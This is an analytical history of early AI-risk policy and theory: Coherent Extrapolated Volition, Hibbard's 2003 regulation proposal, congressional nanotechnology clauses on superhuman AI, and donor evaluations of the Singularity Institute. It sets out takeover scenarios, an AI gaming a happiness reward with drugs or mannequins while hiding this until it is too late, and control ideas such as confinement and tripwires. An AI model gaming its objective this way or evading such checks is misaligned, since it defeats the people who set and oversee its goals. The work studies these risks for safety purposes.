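The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a reference page on a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, gives two main problems with the idea: nobody knows how to implement it, and human values may not converge. On implementation, it quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the task would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless", but he said this about ordinary programming. He wanted the programmers to teach the task to an AI that already had general intelligence.

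That plan leaves the danger in place, because the AI must be safe while it is still learning what people want. Bill Hibbard, who had criticised the institute's Guidelines in 2003, raised this problem in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005). He objected that the theory depends on a mature superintelligence to discover humanity's wishes but does not specify what values guide the machine until it matures. His objection concerns Yudkowsky's "hard part", which the essay deliberately leaves out.

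The definition also lacked mathematics. In a mailing-list post of 12 June 2004, Yudkowsky explained that the AI should work out what humanity would decide, a broader question than what humanity would want. Human choices do not fit expected utility theory, in which a person assigns a number to each outcome and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average. An AI that only tried to satisfy people's wishes might also change people to make their wishes easy to satisfy. He proposed that the AI treat its own decisions as an approximation of humanity's. He was not sure how to formalize this, but he thought the theory had to go in that direction.

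In a later reply to the implementation problem, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on an explanatory website to which Yudkowsky contributed, concedes that CEV is far too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI. The first should carry out a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and CEV might be the aim of the second. CEV would have to run on top of a system that understands what people mean, which would itself run on top of a system that learns goals. If this is right, CEV gives no guidance on the first dangerous machine, the one the early advocates feared most.

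### Would people's wishes agree?

Hibbard expected that the wishes would not converge. A prediction of humanity's future is a range of possible futures, and he doubted that any single volition would fit them all, however powerful the machine.

In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Yudkowsky argued that many disagreements come from factual mistakes, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have, and that extrapolation removes these. He expected hatreds to cancel out and goodwill to add up, as he had expected selfish wishes to cancel out in 2001. His proposal did not require agreement on everything. He hoped for something like emergency first aid, for which the AI might only need to be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would support a measure. If people's extrapolated wishes did not cohere at all, the correct answer would be that humanity doesn't want anything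 in this sense, and the AI should stop.

According to Arbital, the AI should leave pizza toppings alone if people cannot agree on them, but the programmers should suspect the procedure if its output indicates that people do not even agree on wanting to escape destruction by a machine that makes paperclips.

Blaming the procedure is sensible when the result is extinction, where agreement is easy to expect, but most hard cases lie between extinction and toppings. For example, Yudkowsky asks whether an AI should follow the volitions of infants if these would lead them away from ever becoming ordinary humans. He expected most people to say no and a few libertarians to say yes, and he had no evidence that more knowledge would bring the two sides together. Blaming the procedure for every surprising result would also make it impossible to discover that people's wishes conflict. Arbital warns against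 making a dozen attempts at the definition, because the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose flaws nobody could see.

### Hibbard and the rivals

Hibbard thought CEV improved on the Guidelines because it no longer relied on undefined words, but he objected that it ignored politics. The institute seemed to be betting that it would build the first true AI before Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. He found this hard to imagine, and wrote that even if it happened, the American government would seize the project. He cited George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977 and, in Hibbard's account, was threatened with prison if he continued or published.

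He also asked what would happen if CEV failed safely. The AI would shut down, and everyone else would continue building theirs. Yudkowsky had written that humanity would then be no worse off than before. That is true, but by his own account growing computing power was making it easier every year for careless people to destroy everyone, so humanity would return to the same danger with less time left.

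Yudkowsky argued for ignoring politics because a carelessly built AI would kill everyone whatever its makers believed, and because well-funded university researchers were more likely than terrorists to build one. That is a good reason not to fight over whose values to program, but it doesn't address Hibbard's point about rivals and governments. Hibbard had called for state regulation in 2003, but he also thought that anyone who campaigned to stop others from building AI would probably lose, because voters would enjoy its benefits.

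Two of his other objections are weaker. He accused Yudkowsky of assuming that a rival's AI could not tell a human from a drawing of a smile, while CEV would recognise human screams. But the smiley-face AI could distinguish the faces from people and still make them, because they satisfy the goal it has acquired. Hibbard also invoked Gödel's theorem, which shows that a consistent mathematical system of sufficient power contains truths it cannot prove. He inferred that an AI whose goals someone had proved stable would probably be less capable than a human. The theorem does not show that the stability of a particular goal is unprovable, though the institute later met a related obstacle in its mathematical work.

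### How many people have to cooperate

By June 2006 Yudkowsky was circulating a draft chapter that dealt with strategy more directly. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky 2008), written for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, classifies plans by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most people in some large body, such as a legislature or a research field. A local strategy needs only a small group with enough talent and money.

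The classification gave new names to his 2001 conclusions. Speeding up a favored technology (selective support) is a local strategy, slowing down a dangerous one is a majoritarian strategy, and halting it altogether usually requires unanimity, which he thought impossible to get.

He now accepted that a majoritarian strategy sometimes works, given decades. Someone has to start a movement, build it into a recognised force in public policy, and then defeat its opponents. Success depends partly on luck, on events outside anyone's control, and on whether the public is already willing to listen. He warned that history books mostly cover the movements that mattered, though far more came to nothing. He wrote that anyone unwilling to devote their whole life to the work should not bother, and that one person's life would not be enough.

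Most of this fits Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs, who start early because the work takes so long. But Yudkowsky treated that length as a reason to choose a different strategy. He thought it far easier to raise $100 million than to push through a global political change.

The decisive consideration for him was how AI itself would behave, which no strategist can choose. He described four possibilities.

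| What AI turns out to be like | The strategy it calls for |
|---|---|
| A hostile AI can do damage but cannot destroy everyone, and most AIs are Friendly | Majoritarian: get most researchers to build Friendly AIs |
| People can reliably tell which AIs are Friendly, and lend power only to those | Local and fairly easy: build Friendly AIs and take them as allies |
| The first AI to pass some threshold of intelligence decides what happens to everyone | Local and extremely difficult: make that AI Friendly |
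| One hostile AI can destroy everyone, even if Friendly AIs already exist | Unanimous: stop anyone from ever building one |

He planned for a world in which the first AI decides everything. He pointed out that humans had only a slight lead over chimpanzees but ended up with all the technology. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would do more than 19,000 years of thinking in a week, and he imagined one acquiring molecular machines in about that time. In his view, someone therefore had to get Friendly AI right on the first attempt, before anyone else built AI to a lower standard. Holden Karnofsky, who evaluated charities for donors, later called such a plan the world's largest bet on an untested theory, as quoted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*.

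Yudkowsky admitted that he could not calculate the chance of a sudden jump in intelligence, though he thought one likely. He favored planning for a sudden jump because such a plan should do no harm if AI improved slowly, whereas a plan made for slow progress would fail catastrophically if AI improved suddenly. If progress turned out to be slow, he wrote, people could switch to getting most AIs built safely, and the technical work would still be useful.

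The technical work might still be useful after a switch to a majoritarian strategy, but the political work would have to start from nothing, because a theory of stable goals does not produce draft laws or allies in a legislature. By his own estimate a majoritarian strategy takes decades, so anyone who waited to see how fast AI improved would begin it late. This is a good argument for doing difficult technical work and for having somebody else start the political work at the same time. A tiny institute could reasonably choose only one, but the chapter advised a wider public.

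Advocates could also have done work that needed neither a finished theory nor a mass movement. *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI*, a later discussion on the Alignment Forum, quotes a 2004 suggestion of "putting more resources into highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI". The essay *The problem of graceful deference* counts overinvestment in technical research among Yudkowsky's lasting effects on people who joined the field after him. Its author worked on decision theory mainly because Yudkowsky did and it seemed interesting, and regrets giving people an elaborate strategic justification instead of saying so. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that the preference for technical work spread beyond the institute.

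### What a minister or a grant officer could have done

CEV describes what a finished superintelligence should aim at. The programmers of that machine, which did not exist in 2004, would carry it out by running a procedure whose central step nobody could define and whose cost nobody had estimated. The main check on success would be a single yes or no from a Last Judge, if the theory turned out to require one. The essay proposed nothing that a sympathetic minister could have told officials to do.

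A grant officer would also have had little to evaluate, since CEV came with no staff, budget or promised result. A modest grant might have supported parts of it. For example, two philosophers and a mathematician could have spent a year defining "muddle" for a single person choosing among three options, and published what they found. Yudkowsky did not want to raise money for this, because he thought other problems came first.

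Arbital suggests a more political use for CEV, as a procedure that rivals could accept in advance. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree to settle the question by experiment. Similarly, people with opposed values might agree now on the procedure that a later AI project should follow, since nobody yet knows the result. A government could sign up to that, much as British ministers signed up to "prevention". But enforcing it would require someone to check that the project was really computing humanity's volition, and Arbital mentions checks and balances without describing any. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that an inspector cannot verify what an AI and its makers really want, and his argument applies equally here.

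The 2008 chapter comes closer to a policy proposal, in a single sentence. Yudkowsky wrote that if a majority of safe AIs would be enough, legislation could require researchers to report publicly how they intend to make their AIs Friendly, or could penalise those whose AIs cause damage. He accepted that such laws would not prevent every mistake, a change from 2001, when he had held out for a law that guaranteed success. A legislator could have worked from this sentence, but Yudkowsky did not say which country should go first, which agency would read the reports, or how large the penalties should be. He offered the laws as an illustration for a situation he did not expect. The $100 million in the same chapter is also only an illustration, with no plan for spending it.

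### A problem for philosophers

A defender of CEV could say that officials were the wrong audience. A philosopher may need only a good problem to start work, and the essay contains several, such as how to weigh a strong wish against many weak ones and who should count as a member of humanity.

Several writers took up questions about CEV. The LessWrong Wiki lists a 2010 paper by Nick Tarleton on CEV as an approach to machine ethics, and a piece by Luke Muehlhauser that connects CEV with Arrow's theorem, a proof that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. In other pieces listed there, Wei Dai, Vladimir Slepnev and Alexander Kruel raise difficulties or objections.

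Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was definite enough for Thomas Cederborg to find a serious fault in one version of it. Arbital defends the influence of small, determined groups using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates for different moral views bargain. People who care strongly about animals could then protect them without a majority. In Bostrom's original version, each delegate has some chance of becoming dictator if the talks fail. Cederborg considered a case in which 1% of people sincerely wanted to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell was 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if every other dictator would create heaven, failed talks would give ordinary people a 99% chance of +1 and a 1% chance of −100, an average of −0.01. Ordinary people would do better to give the 1% all the world's resources and be left with nothing, which counts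 as zero. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the random dictator as a starting point. He added that present-day humans probably shouldn't attempt CEV anyway.

CEV had some success as a research problem, but it came slowly and mostly within Yudkowsky's own community. The earliest dated reply on the wiki's list appeared six years after the essay, and most of the others are posts by LessWrong regulars. Yudkowsky had not encouraged even the regulars to respond, since he had called arguing about CEV's results useless and charged money for it.

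Colin Allen, an outside philosopher, read Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI for guidance and was disappointed. His comment appeared alongside Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a chapter that opens with the same warning as the one from 2008. Allen could not fault the chapter's general rules, but he thought they "give no practical advice", like "buy low, sell high". He noted that Yudkowsky cited nothing more recent than 2004, although others had since proposed specific designs for well-behaved machines, and asked where someone who wanted to program a Friendly AI should begin.

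## Policy proposals from outside the institute, 2003 to 2013

While the Singularity Institute was advising governments to leave AI alone, a few people elsewhere tried to work out what a government could usefully do. Bill Hibbard, the Wisconsin computer scientist who had criticised the institute's Guidelines, wrote one of the earliest detailed plans in May 2003 because Yudkowsky challenged him to.

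### Who will own the machines

In his critique of 9 May, Hibbard worried less about careless programmers than about rich and powerful institutions. He expected the most dangerous AIs to run on computers costing $5 billion, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. Whoever owned the big computers would choose what the AIs valued, so a corporation's AI would pursue profit and a government's would pursue political and military power. Researchers with better intentions might make the breakthroughs, but they would publish them, sell them or make them for an employer. Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement could force governments to regulate AI in everyone's interest, through an agency that monitored its development. He had in mind rules like those that stop companies from selling dangerous cars and household chemicals.

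Yudkowsky replied within a day that there was nothing to fight over. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as well give it values that represented all of humanity, and that anyone who wanted to give it selfish values probably understood too little to control it at all. He also listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making, and rejected all of them. Two are directly relevant to regulation: that AI would improve gradually and at about the same rate everywhere, and that government workers could look at a design and tell whether it was safe.

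He made one large concession. He wrote that an AI that had major social effects but could not rapidly improve itself was not the kind he worried about, and that he might dismiss the dispute over it as ordinary politics. The two men were partly arguing about different kinds of AI, because Hibbard also worried about AIs that could not rapidly improve themselves. Hibbard thought the dangerous AIs would be those able to form close personal relations with huge numbers of people, which fits today's chatbots better than anything that existed in 2003.

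### A rule for fast learning machines

On 26 May Yudkowsky issued a challenge that he said no advocate of AI regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The advocate also had to believe that the rule would improve humanity's chances if a government tried to enforce it. An answer would have to specify roughly who acts and what they do, but not what the rule would cost or who would persuade a legislature to pay for it.

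Hibbard answered three days later. Under his rule, any machine that learns and can perform at least N mathematical operations per second must start out being rewarded only for human happiness. He defined learning as a change in the machine's responses over time. Experts on human behaviour would train a separate program to measure happiness by recognising it in faces, voices and body language.

He guessed that N should be about 10^15, high enough not to restrict ordinary software and low enough to prevent an intelligence far above the human level. Most weather models would be allowed at any speed because they do not learn. Someone with a harmless learning program that needed more power could apply for an exemption, and inspectors would check how they used it. Courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

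Hibbard pointed to a computing facility that performed 4 × 10^13 operations per second as the kind of place where machine intelligence would probably first appear. His threshold, N, was 25 times higher, at 10^15, so the rule would not have restricted that facility when it took effect. This would have made the rule easier to pass, since owners usually fight legislation that threatens their interests. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as computers get faster. A single high-end AI chip can now perform about 10^15 operations per second, so legislators would have had to keep revising N, as they must with today's computing thresholds.

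He offered a strict and a looser way of enforcing the rule. Under the strict version, only a government project could develop learning machines above the threshold, apart from the exempted programs. The project, which he compared to the Manhattan Project, could include private contractors and several competing designs, and its large budget would draw talented designers away from illegal work. Under the looser version, the government would also license private projects and place inspectors inside their design teams. The designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were complying. In both versions, the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee a review of every design.

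Hibbard proposed to start with chips in detecting illegal projects, because few companies can make them, though anyone can buy them. Every chip above a certain speed would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on one closely connected problem, and would stop if it had no inspection certificate. He suggested setting that speed at a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N. At a thousandth, the threshold would be 10^12 operations per second, and an owner could run 999 chips of that speed without permission. Alternatively, the government could forbid the open sale of faster chips and reserve them for inspected computing centres. Hibbard took the idea of a built-in mechanism from an industry plan, which he opposed, to put copyright protection in chips.

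He also relied on human weakness, since an ambitious AI project needs many people, and some of them will take a bribe or quarrel with a colleague and talk to the police. For other countries, he suggested treaties like those that control certain weapons. The treaties would ban military use of learning machines above the threshold and set up bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency to coordinate inspection and regulation.

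This plan avoids much of Yudkowsky's 2001 argument that a ban would fail because a lone hacker could eventually build an AI. Hibbard thought machine intelligence was overwhelmingly likely to come from a large facility, which the authorities could find by the resources it used. He also expected enforcement to be temporary, since safe AIs could take over the job after the singularity.

Hibbard admitted that he had no experience of politics, regulation, security or police work, and he expected professionals to rewrite the plan at much greater length. He also listed events that would make it fail. A new technology might let anyone with $100 million build devices capable of 10^30 operations per second. Somebody might reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second, a ten-thousandth of his threshold. Saddam Hussein might spend his truckloads of banknotes on a million PlayStation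 2s and hire brilliant designers to work in a remote part of Kazakhstan. Hibbard argued that AI would probably be unsafe without regulation, but he didn't claim to have found the right rule.

### Happiness read from a face

Yudkowsky replied the same day, objecting to the happiness requirement. In passages that Hibbard quoted in his answer of 30 May, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could satisfy it with a drug that made everyone blissful, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He expected the rule to seem to work while the AI was too weak to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose if it tried, so that people would notice the fault only when it was too late.

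Hibbard answered that this described a stupid machine that grabs whatever satisfies it immediately. An intelligent machine, he argued, would build a model of the world and use it to predict the long-term effects of its actions. It would learn that people are happy when they have loving families, enough food, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappy when they are lonely, ill or addicted to drugs. He compared it to a baby, who first values warmth, milk and smiles and later loves its mother. He said that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it had never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

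The reply is wrong about what a better model would do for the AI. Suppose the happiness program scores each face from 0 to 1, and the AI can choose between two plans. Good housing and medicine would raise the average score of 6 billion people to 0.8, for a total of 4.8 billion. A quintillion mannequins with perfect smiles would average 1, for a total of 10^18. The mannequin plan scores higher whether the AI maximizes the average or the total, and a more intelligent AI is more likely to think of it. Hibbard's affection for his wife doesn't support his reply, because he cares about her and takes her voice as a sign of how she is, while his rule would reward the AI for producing the sign.

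In 2006, while he and Hibbard were still arguing, Yudkowsky said the problem was common to the methods Hibbard wanted to use, and that one could always appeal to some unspecified better algorithm. Hibbard did so in a reply that Yudkowsky later quoted, promising a recogniser more accurate than any human. Greater accuracy might exclude the mannequins, but not the drug, because the people taking it really would be smiling.

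Hibbard's best point was about regulation. He wrote that the same objection applies to any value defined by things one can observe. The institute had avoided the objection by leaving words such as "good" undefined, which would let a company interpret them however it liked. Inspectors need requirements they can check, but a powerful AI may find a way to meet any such requirement without doing what the legislators wanted. Neither man had a solution to this problem in 2003.

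Most of Hibbard's scheme, however, does not depend on the happiness requirement. A legislator could have deleted that requirement and kept the licences, the inspectors, the chip controls and the treaties. With these, a government could have found out who was building powerful learning machines and had the legal means to stop them, though the measures would not have made any AI safe. In the passages that Hibbard quoted, Yudkowsky objected to the legislators and did not discuss these measures. He wrote that Congress could not understand how little it knew. He added that if he were given to passing regulations, which he wasn't, he would prohibit the kind of reward-driven AI that Hibbard proposed. That ban would also have been a specific regulation, but he didn't develop it. Hibbard replied that it would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence.

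### A bill with a line about superhuman AI

Congress was already considering a bill that mentioned the subject. On 9 April 2003 the House Science Committee had held a hearing on the risks and ethics of nanotechnology, because it was about to approve a large research programme in the field. The hearing's charter, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), lists the inventor and AI pioneer Ray Kurzweil among the witnesses. According to a summary headed *House Science Committee*, Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, asked the witnesses how soon artificial intelligence would surpass human intelligence, and their answers ranged from 25 to 45 years.

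On 1 May the committee met to amend the bill, and Sherman offered four amendments, two of them with Chris Bell of Texas. The House Science Committee's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), its report on the bill, records what happened to each:

- Research on ethical concerns would cover the environment and the possible development of "non-human intelligence". The committee adopted this.
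- The National Academy of Sciences would study whether nanotechnology needed safety standards. The committee adopted this, and the amended bill listed AI among seven topics for the study.
- The programme's annual report would show how much it spent on research into societal and ethical concerns. The committee adopted this.
- At least 5% of the programme's money would go to research on its social and ethical implications. The committee rejected this.

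The bill authorised $2.36 billion over three years, so the 5% would have been about $118 million. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) reported that Sherman argued nanotechnology was as explosive as nuclear technology. Some members supported him, but others doubted that Congress should fix an amount. The amendments that passed cost little or nothing, which fits Kingdon's criterion of tolerable cost.

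Sherman was almost certainly the source of the AI language in the final law. The version of the U.S. Senate's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) introduced in January does not mention AI in its parts on social concerns. The Senate Commerce Committee's September report on the bill, also titled *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), describes fears that tiny self-copying robots might wipe out humanity and that inhaled particles might be toxic, but not fears about intelligent machines.

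The two houses then agreed on a joint version, which authorised nearly $3.7 billion in spending over four years, according to The Scientist's *US Congress OKs nanotech bill*. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* requires the programme to consider ethical, legal and environmental concerns, including the use of nanotechnology "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". It is unclear who changed Sherman's "non-human intelligence" to this more exact phrase. Congress also ordered a one-time study of the need for standards or guidelines, with AI as one of several topics, but set aside no money for AI.

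Commissioning a study is an official step, so this counts as government uptake, though on a very small scale. Congress was interested in AI only as something nanotechnology might help produce. It put no agency in charge of AI risk and did not ask anyone to study AI that ran on ordinary chips.

The committees' witness lists for 2003 include government officials, company executives, university researchers and an investor, but nobody from the Singularity Institute. Kurzweil and the president of the Foresight Institute came closest to speaking for people who expected superhuman machines. In its summary of their hearing, the House Science Committee mentions calls for public debate and for early research on ethical concerns, but no measure aimed at AI. An advocate may have written to a member privately, but the committee's account doesn't mention it.

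The Foresight Institute may have had more influence than its single seat suggests. Sherman proposed a study that would consider self-replicating machines, their release into nature, and encryption. Foresight's safety guidelines, which Yudkowsky had discussed in 2001, already covered self-replicating devices and encryption. Nobody has shown that Sherman's staff used the guidelines, and the overlap may be a coincidence. But Kingdon would expect such an overlap when one group has a document ready and another does not.

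Hibbard mentions that the institute's followers discussed the hearing testimony on SL4, their mailing list. He cites the discussion as an example of people resisting regulation because they saw it as interference with their research. His own draft rule, which he posted to the list, came four weeks after the committee had amended the bill.

A much smaller request would have suited the occasion better. The House bill authorised $350 million for the National Science Foundation in its first year. An advocate could have asked for 1% of that, $3.5 million, for research on how to control machines more intelligent than people, with the foundation's usual reviewers choosing the projects. That request would have specified who would act, what they would do, what it would cost and, at least roughly, how success would be checked. The committee might well have refused, as it refused the 5%. But it was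 considering a bill that was likely to pass, and one member cared about the subject, yet the people who had thought about AI risk the longest did not want anything from the committee.

Sherman remained interested in superhuman intelligence. In *Engineered Intelligence*, a 2007 speech that he updated in 2013, he called its creation more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons (Sherman, 2007). He had urged DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build useful computers that lacked self-awareness or at least ambition, by which he meant a desire to survive and to change the world to ensure survival. Otherwise he mostly asked philosophers, scientists and theologians to start thinking about the subject. He had also chaired the House subcommittee on nuclear proliferation, so he was well placed to judge the least developed part of Hibbard's plan, a treaty with inspectors. The speech cites a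 futurist and a magazine article on the subject, but no proposal from anyone working on AI risk.

### Treaties and research grants

Carl Shulman's 2009 conference paper, *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions*, examined whether states could use arms control to restrain a race to build self-improving AI, a question Hibbard had covered in only two sentences.

A year later, a law professor at Northwestern University made a proposal that a government could have started on much sooner. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) argued that the United States should fund research into Friendly AI rather than ban AI or regulate it heavily. He took the term from the Singularity Institute and cited *Creating Friendly AI* repeatedly, so by then the institute's ideas had reached at least one person who wrote about government professionally.

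McGinnis's case against a ban was similar to Yudkowsky's but gave more attention to war. He argued that states want AI for military advantage, and that a country that gave it up would leave it to worse ones. A ban would also be harder to verify than one on nuclear weapons, since a bomb needs large industrial plants and AI research can be done in a garage. Bill Joy had suggested that scientists take an oath not to do dangerous research. McGinnis replied that many would refuse, that governments would not let others keep it, and that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will lead to dangerous AI.

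He was much more optimistic than the institute about the danger. He argued that animals put their own survival first because evolution favoured those that did, and that nobody needs to build an AI by evolution. He allowed that some methods, such as a tournament in which AIs advance by defeating one another, might still produce a machine with a will to power. But he thought indifference to human welfare was the greater problem, and one "much more easily cured", because people could program the machine to give weight to human values. Yudkowsky regarded that as the hard part. The disagreement hardly weakens the proposal, because a difficult cure is all the more reason to fund research into it.

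McGinnis chose grants because he thought the government knew too little to use other kinds of funding. It could not write a list of requirements for a Friendly AI project, and it could not offer a prize because nobody could define the finished product clearly enough to say who had won. He proposed to copy the National Institutes of Health, the agency that pays for much American medical research. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would choose projects designed both to advance AI and to include suitable safeguards. The programme would begin small and grow once it had been "shown to actually advance the goals of friendly AI".

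In a footnote, McGinnis explained where he disagreed with the institute, which seemed to want the government not to intervene. He wanted the government to provide selective support by funding Friendly AI, giving it enough momentum to beat less friendly versions.

The proposal has two gaps. McGinnis called the first stage "modest and inexpensive" without naming a sum or an agency. He also made growth depend on progress towards a goal that, by his own account, nobody could define. Peer review partly fills the second gap, because reviewers can tell whether a proof about a self-modifying program is correct even if they cannot tell how much closer it brings anyone to a safe machine. Medical researchers likewise work without an agreed description of perfect health.

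Another difficulty is that McGinnis's panels would have funded faster AI development along with safer AI. He wanted both because he hoped advanced AI would help democracies foresee the dangers of other new technologies. Someone who believed, as Yudkowsky did, that safety was already falling behind would have wanted the grants to go to safety alone.

### Regulation on the institute's own list

By 2013 there were enough ideas to fill a long survey. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy issued one that year as a technical report, and a physics journal published a version of it online in December 2014. That version, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2014), cites more than 300 works. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks.) The journal lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Singularity Institute's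 new name, as an affiliation, so the survey did not come wholly from outside the institute.

The 2013 survey "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" sorts the proposals into three categories. Societal proposals concern what governments and the public should do. External constraints limit what an AI can do regardless of its goals, for example by confining it. Internal design proposals aim to give the AI the right goals. The institute had put nearly all its effort into this third category.

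Their favoured options come from all three categories. For the medium term they list:

- regulation;
- merging humans with machines;
- confinement;
- "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions;
- deliberate weaknesses in an AI's motivation, which would make it easier to control.

For the long term, they prefer AIs that learn human values and AIs whose design resembles the human mind. They describe their analysis as preliminary.

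*Creating Friendly AI* had marked regulation with a minus sign, but twelve years later a publication linked to the same institute named it among the most promising options. This was partly because the two men argue that any plan must ensure that most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, are either safe or unable to do much harm, and that making only some of them safe is not enough. In Yudkowsky's terms, that calls for a majoritarian strategy or a nearly unanimous one. His local strategy could meet the standard only if the first safe AI restrained all the others.

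As a survey, it gave readers a choice of approaches and left it to others to write a plan. An official who wanted to know what to do could have learned from it that regulation was worth considering, whereas in 2003 they would have had to find Hibbard's messages.

### Prices and sponsors

The proposals that did ask a government to do something definite differ most in what they cost and who supported them.

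| | Who acts | What they do | What it costs | How success is checked | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's rule, 2003 | The US government, with the National Academies overseeing review | Control learning machines above about 10^15 operations per second and require a happiness value | "Huge resources" for the government project, with no sum | Inspectors and reviewers compare each design with the rule | One computer scientist |
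| Sherman's 5%, 2003 | Agencies in the nanotechnology programme | Pay for research on social and ethical implications | About $118 million over three years | Spending figures in an annual report to Congress | Two members of Congress |
| The AI clauses in the 2003 Act | The same programme and the National Research Council | Consider superhuman AI as a concern, and study the need for standards | No sum for AI | The council delivers its study | Congress |
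| McGinnis's grants, 2010 | The federal government, through expert panels | Pay for research on Friendly AI | "Modest", with no sum | Panels choose the projects, and the programme grows if it helps | One law professor |

Sherman's 5% proposal was the only one with both a stated cost and a sponsor in office, but it was not mainly about AI, and it was defeated. Hibbard's plan was the most detailed about what a government should do, and McGinnis's would have been the easiest to start, but neither man named an organisation that would press for his plan. Hibbard thought the police would enforce his rule properly only if an "aggressive public movement", like the consumer and environmental movements, kept pushing them, and no such movement existed for AI in 2003.

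## What donors were offered, 2010 to 2012

The Singularity Institute wanted nothing from governments, but it depended on private donors and had to tell them why they should give. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) summarized its case for newcomers in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They called the promotion of Friendly AI the institute's primary approach and briefly discussed the alternative of restricting AI worldwide, which Bill Joy and others had suggested. They thought a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce because AI might cure diseases and lower the risk of nuclear war, and would give an advantage to whoever had it.

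The institute hoped to prove what an AI was trying to do, even if nobody could prove that it would succeed. In the same way, inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, might show that it searches for winning positions but can't show that it will beat Garry Kasparov. The institute's proof would have to hold while the AI rewrote itself, perhaps a million times in a row, because a single bad change could be catastrophic.

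They proposed four lines of research:

- Friendly AI, in which computer scientists would look for designs that can rewrite themselves and keep the same goals;
- emulation of individual human brains on computers, in case people with known motives offer a safer route to AI;
- models of how AI might develop and what could go wrong, drawing on game theory, economics and computer security;
- better institutions, including better forecasting and ways for countries to cooperate and avoid an arms race.

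The institute was too small to do all this and wanted to get other people started. It planned to take more visiting fellows, extend its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and write more papers. A donor could learn roughly who would do the research, but not what it would cost or how to tell whether it was going well. The paper's plans end with an invitation to send in cost-benefit analyses, which suggests the institute had few of its own.

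### No immediate plans for more money

GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities and recommends a few to donors, had received several questions about the institute. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote in a blog post, *Singularity Summit* (2010), that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at those risks. But he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor.

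In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's fellows programme, and published his notes. The institute spent about $500,000 a year, including $226,000 on four full-time salaries and about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year, on the fellows programme. It had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year. Peter Thiel, the technology investor, gave $250,000 of that, between a third and a half of the total.

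Karnofsky asked whether substantially more funding would allow the institute to do substantially more. He was told that it had no immediate plans for more funding. A panel of experts on confusing subjects such as nutrition did need money, but the panel might not belong to the institute. The staff were also thinking about better living and working space. Once they had the right theory and the right people, a project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year, but they were still laying the groundwork. Karnofsky concluded that the institute was not yet asking GiveWell to recommend it to new donors.

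He also questioned the institute's competence. He accepted that a hostile AI could destroy humanity and that a friendly one would be immensely valuable. But he saw few achievements, such as patents, commercial products or publications outside philosophy, that would convince an outsider that the institute's staff were the right people to build a friendly one. He suggested that a group with rare insight into AI should be able to make better speech recognition or translation software. The institute was reluctant, because knowledge that helped people build AI might help the wrong people. It could point to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of its ideas, found none, and become a donor.

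A written plan for spending the next $500,000 would have addressed the lack of a use for more money, but it would have done little to ease doubts about competence, which only achievements could remove.

Karnofsky took up the suggestion that he talk to Tallinn, and they discussed what the institute might produce besides awareness of the danger (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn wanted tools that would make AI development safer, such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that shut an AI down if it departs from expected behaviour. He admitted that nobody could put a value on such tools without knowing how far present-day AI was from the dangerous kind. Karnofsky had the same worry about the institute's work generally, and compared some of it to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

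### The dispute over the notes

A defender of the institute later wrote on LessWrong that calling this an interview with the institute was "a complete lie". He said that Murray ran a student summer programme and knew nothing about the finances, and he compared the interview to asking a random boy scout about the funding needs of the Boy Scouts of America. He believed that no leader or board member had seen the notes before publication.

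Karnofsky answered that he had written to Michael Vassar, the institute's president, to ask whom to meet, and that Vassar had arranged for him to see Murray. One of the institute's donors and another person connected with the institute were also in the room. Afterwards Murray asked Karnofsky to send the notes to Vassar and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, and both replied with corrections. The defender thanked Karnofsky and said he had not known this.

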